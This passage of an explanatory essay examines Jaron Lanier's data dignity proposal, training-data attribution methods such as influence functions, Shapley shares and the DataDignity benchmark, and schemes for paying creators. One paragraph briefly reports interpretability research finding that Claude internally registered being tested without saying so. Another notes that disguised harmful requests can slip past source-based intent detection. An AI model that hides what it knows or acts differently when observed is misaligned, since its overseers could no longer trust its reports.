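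Asking the model whether it has feelings doesn't help much either. Its training data is full of people describing their feelings, so it could produce a convincing description whether or not it had any. In the addition experiment, the model described its own working fluently but incorrectly, using an explanation it had learned from people. A denial of feelings is equally suspect, since developers can train a model to give one.

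Newer methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. The better the rebuilt pattern matches the original, the more information the description must have carried. With this method they found cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it. They corroborated such findings with independent methods, which is useful to anyone who needs to know whether a model behaves differently under observation. "Believed" here means that the information was present in the model's activity, and the method can't show whether any conscious experience came with it.

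## Can the people behind an output be traced and paid?

Data dignity could work even if Lanier's description of the models is partly wrong. If a model developed its own method for adding numbers, most of what it learned still came from people, and a company could in principle credit and pay them.

According to NAB Amplify's account of the essay, Lanier wants a system that traces the people who made the most unusual and influential contributions to a model, credits those who want it, and pays them. The system might not account for the billions of people who made what he calls "ambient contributions", but unions, guilds and professional groups could bring in more of them over time. Technology companies would earn fees, and Lanier thinks they would also benefit because they need people to supply new kinds of data.

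In David Eagleman's podcast episode *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), Lanier described a chatbot that, when asked for a Christmas card, would also list the dozen most important sources and let the user replace one with another. For a picture of a cat, the system might have to report, to be accurate, that a million photographs would have done just as well. Lanier therefore wants to measure both how much each contribution mattered and how easily another could replace it.

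The proposal goes back to *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, which Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl wrote for Harvard Business Review in September 2018. Lanier credits the name "data dignity" to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

He now presents the idea as an alternative to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, a 2026 Foresight Institute podcast, he argues that a basic income would be unstable. He told Eagleman that he doesn't want a future in which everybody lives on a basic income, is the same and feels useless. Where automation removes jobs, he would rather create a new "creative class" than a new "dependent class". But he accepts that we can't expect everybody to be creative. People with no unusual data to sell would still need an income, so it's hard to see how data dignity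 could replace a basic income for them.

### What would count as influence?

The obvious way to find out whether a document mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Researchers call this a leave-one-out test. Doing this for every document in a large model's training data is too expensive for anyone, since each test means training a new model.

Influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. They estimate how an output would change if a document had counted for slightly more or slightly less in training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula, in which *z* is a training document and *q* is the output someone wants to explain:

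influence of *z* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient ∇L lists how the loss would change if each of the model's weights moved a little. H describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights, and its inverse converts one document's gradient into an estimate of how far that document would move the weights. The score is high when the changes that help the model predict the document also make the output more likely. A sentence naming Warsaw as the capital of Poland should therefore score much higher for the answer "Warsaw" than a knitting pattern would.

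For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well three approximations work. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. When only the model trained with those sentences learned the fact or pattern, they had good reason to think the sentences were responsible, and could check whether the influence scores identified them.

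On average the scores favoured the right sentences, but tracing facts was difficult. At best, 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of one method's top results mentioned only one half. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues think scored well partly because the method gave extra weight to very short texts.

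Some of these results may not be errors, because a model may learn something about France's capital from sentences that mention only Paris. But a payment system would then have to pay people who never stated the fact.

In the USC Annenberg article, Lanier proposes turning off the influence of malicious or incompetent sources as a safety measure. The same experiment suggests this would be difficult. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences supporting each fact, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on those facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Their filter probably missed some sentences, and a developer trying to remove a bad source's influence would have the same problem.

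The evidence from larger models isn't much better than that from small ones, which might be unusually hard to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a test on models with 7 and 35 billion weights in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data.

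An approach that needs less computing power is to search the training data for documents that support the output. Some methods compare words, while others compare meanings or the model's internal activity. But a document that supports the output did not necessarily influence it. If a thousand newspapers printed the same fact, a search may pick the one whose wording is closest to the answer, though the model might have learned the fact just as well without it.

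Which documents get credit for an output depends heavily on the method used to trace it. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 models. Methods that used the same kind of information often agreed about which of two documents mattered more, but methods that used different kinds agreed much less. Rankings based on gradients and rankings based on similarity of meaning were almost uncorrelated. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Both sides in a royalty dispute would have a reason to do this.

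### Lanier's own test

Lanier has worked on the problem himself. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), all of Microsoft, took the search approach in *DataDignity* and built a test for which they knew the right answers. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They then trained nine small open models further on these articles and their variants, asked the models questions about the articles, and tried to find the article behind each answer.

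Suppose one article describes an imaginary lighthouse and names its architect. The model answers a question about the architect, and the search method has to rank the articles by how well they support the answer. The researchers made this harder by adding decoys that kept the topic and much of the wording but removed or changed the crucial facts, such as an article about the same lighthouse that doesn't name the architect. A method that only looks for articles about lighthouses will rank this decoy too high.

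Their best method is a small neural network that matches answers with their sources. They trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers with a true source among the top ten results, averaged over the nine models.

| How the researchers asked | Best baseline | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
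| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| With many words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirectly | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

This is a solid improvement, especially since Li and colleagues compared their method with the best of eleven existing ones for each model and type of question. The improvement was also generally larger on larger models, which is encouraging for tracing the outputs of much bigger commercial models.

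The weak result on indirect questions matters more for safety than for royalties. Lanier told Eagleman that a list of sources would give "an x-ray into intent". If someone disguised a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a cake recipe, a text about bombs among the top sources would reveal the real request. But an indirect question is roughly this kind of disguise, and the method missed the true source of such questions more than four times out of five.

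Li and colleagues also warn that a document's high rank is evidence that it supports an answer, but doesn't prove that it caused the answer. They offer their system as an aid to human reviewers and say it should not assign legal or causal responsibility automatically. A system that paid royalties on every output would have to do something very close to this automatic assignment.

Tracing an output through a commercial model's full training data would be much harder than this test. The researchers had a complete list of a few thousand candidate articles, while a commercial developer has billions of documents and usually keeps the list secret. The facts in the test were invented, so the answers could hardly have come from anywhere else, whereas real facts appear in many places, often copied from one another. The researchers also had examples with known sources for their method to learn from,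 and nobody has a reliable set of those for ChatGPT. Finally, they asked about facts, and it isn't clear which document a method should find when the output is a joke in a familiar style, or when the model learned the ability behind it by trial and error.

### Dividing the money

Suppose that a company could measure all this correctly. It would still need a rule for dividing the money, because contributions overlap.

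Suppose a model can produce an answer worth 60 with document A alone, 40 with document B alone, and 80 with both. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, considers every order in which the documents could be added and gives each document the average of what it adds. If A comes first, it adds 60 and B adds 20. If B comes first, it adds 40 and A adds 40. A's share is therefore 50, the average of 60 and 40, and B's is 30, the average of 20 and 40. The shares add up to the full 80.

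A leave-one-out test would credit A with 40, because the value falls from 80 to 40 without A, and would credit B with 20. The remaining 20 would be credited to neither.

The difference is starker with duplicates. Suppose A and B are copies of the same agency report, published by two newspapers and worth 60 alone or together. Whichever copy is added first contributes 60 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a Shapley share of 30. The leave-one-out test gives each copy zero, because removing one loses no value while the other remains.

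Calculating Shapley shares exactly would require the value of every possible combination of documents, and 30 documents already have more than a billion combinations. Researchers therefore have to approximate again. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) mentions an existing proposal to pay creators according to their Shapley shares.

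Owners can also manipulate the shares. If A's owner posts a second copy under another name, the three identical documents get 20 each. The owner now collects 40 instead of 30, and B's share falls from 30 to 20, though nobody has written anything new. A real system would have to detect copies and decide who wrote the original.

Eagleman asked why, if John Smith's poems were the main influence on a new poem, the money should stop with Smith, who was himself influenced by his whole culture. Lanier answered that we have to treat people as sources, partly on faith, because technology makes no sense without people to serve. He called the result "rough justice" and would leave serious cases of copying to the existing legal system. This is a reasonable answer, since copyright already limits which influences count, and a payment system could too. But each person's share would then depend partly on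 a shared decision about authorship, which no calculation could replace.

### Small payments and weak sellers

If a company set aside $10 billion a year and divided it equally among five billion people, each would get $2. Lanier accepts that most individual payments would be tiny. He told Eagleman that someone whose photograph of a shoe helped make a picture might get much less than a nickel.

Lanier puts his hopes in exceptional contributions, including kinds of data that don't exist yet. He imagines a future in which people use machines to alter their bodies so they can fly through open space without a suit, and the AI in those machines has learned from a new profession of data creators. The best of these creators might get rich, but their income would depend on developers still needing new human data and having no cheaper way to get it.

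*The AI Dividend*, a July 2023 proposal on Schneier on Security, would instead have large technology companies that train on public data pay into a fund, from which every American would receive money. It rejects individual tracing as difficult and invasive, and warns that paying people in proportion to the words or images they produce would encourage "endless drivel", some of it written by AI.

This objection applies less to Lanier's version because he wants to pay for influence and originality, so a millionth cat picture would earn almost nothing. But people would still write whatever the payment formula rewarded. If a company had based payments on the scoring method that favoured "Buenos Aires, October 23.", writers would have had a financial incentive to publish many short fragments.

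NAB Amplify objected that people need to bargain collectively to have any value online, and that Lanier didn't address this. This objection is slightly unfair, since he mentions unions and guilds, but he expects them to emerge "over time", after the system exists. Writers would need them earlier, when someone is deciding what share of the revenue to pay out.

Wührl and colleagues describe how uneven this negotiation would be. Publishers and platforms have far greater legal resources than individual writers, and some have licensed writers' work without asking them. Large platforms can also change their terms once it has become hard to leave. One person can even have conflicting interests. For example, a writer may want payment for her books but illustrate them with free AI-generated pictures.

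Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single system of attribution can suit everyone. They propose that creators, users and the companies that stand between them negotiate attribution separately for each use, such as fact-checking or help with creative writing. The parties would agree on what needs credit, such as a newspaper's investigation but not the fact that grass is green, and on what the credit is for. They would then build a system and test whether it achieves those aims.

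They make a useful distinction between money and recognition. A blanket licence, in which a company pays one fee to use a whole collection, can sometimes provide money without detailed tracing, but a writer who wants to become known as an expert needs her name attached to her work. If they are right, Lanier's hard technical problem of tracing an output to the people behind it matters more for credit than for payment.

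Negotiation does not remove the imbalance of power, and a weak party may agree to a bad deal. Wührl and colleagues support collective bargaining for this reason. Their approach also depends on developers disclosing their training data, which commercial services generally don't do.

### What companies pay for now

The largest well-known payment to authors compensates them for past copying. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, regardless of how much a book had influenced Claude's answers. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law, so only the pirated copies were still in dispute.

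Licensing deals mainly pay for access. In 2024, for example, News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use current and archived articles from its newspapers. Such deals are much easier to run than data dignity because the AI company needs to know only whose collection it is using. They also favour owners of large collections, and whether the individual writer gets anything depends on her contract.

When Microsoft launched its MAI models in June 2026, it promoted them to business customers as trained on commercially licensed data. But ComplexDiscovery reported that the accompanying technical paper also described a crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages, which the company then filtered. Licensing part of the data pays the owners of that part but not the people who wrote the rest.

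Microsoft has also looked into influence, which is what Lanier wants companies to pay for. According to Voice of Nigeria's *Microsoft Embarks On Research To Trace AI Training Data*, a job advertisement for a research intern described a project to show that developers can train models so that the effect of particular photos or books on an output can be "efficiently and usefully estimated". ITdaily's *Microsoft Aims to Acknowledge Relevant AI Training Data in Responses* (2025) suggested that such research could make it possible to compensate creators, but cautioned that it might not lead to a solution. The project itself did not pay any contributors.

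Credit may be most practical in systems that look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Loukides and O'Reilly (2023) argued that this technique brings Lanier's vision much closer because it connects a response to the documents used to write it. A company could count how often its system retrieves each document and pay accordingly. These payments would reflect a document's influence more closely than a flat licence fee, although a retrieved document doesn't always affect the answer.

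Retrieval alone doesn't guarantee the writer any income. Wührl and colleagues note that readers satisfied with a chatbot's answer may never visit the source, and cite reports of falling human traffic to the original sites. Retrieval also identifies only the documents the system looked up for that answer. The people whose writing trained the model to read those documents and compose a reply remain as hard to trace as before.
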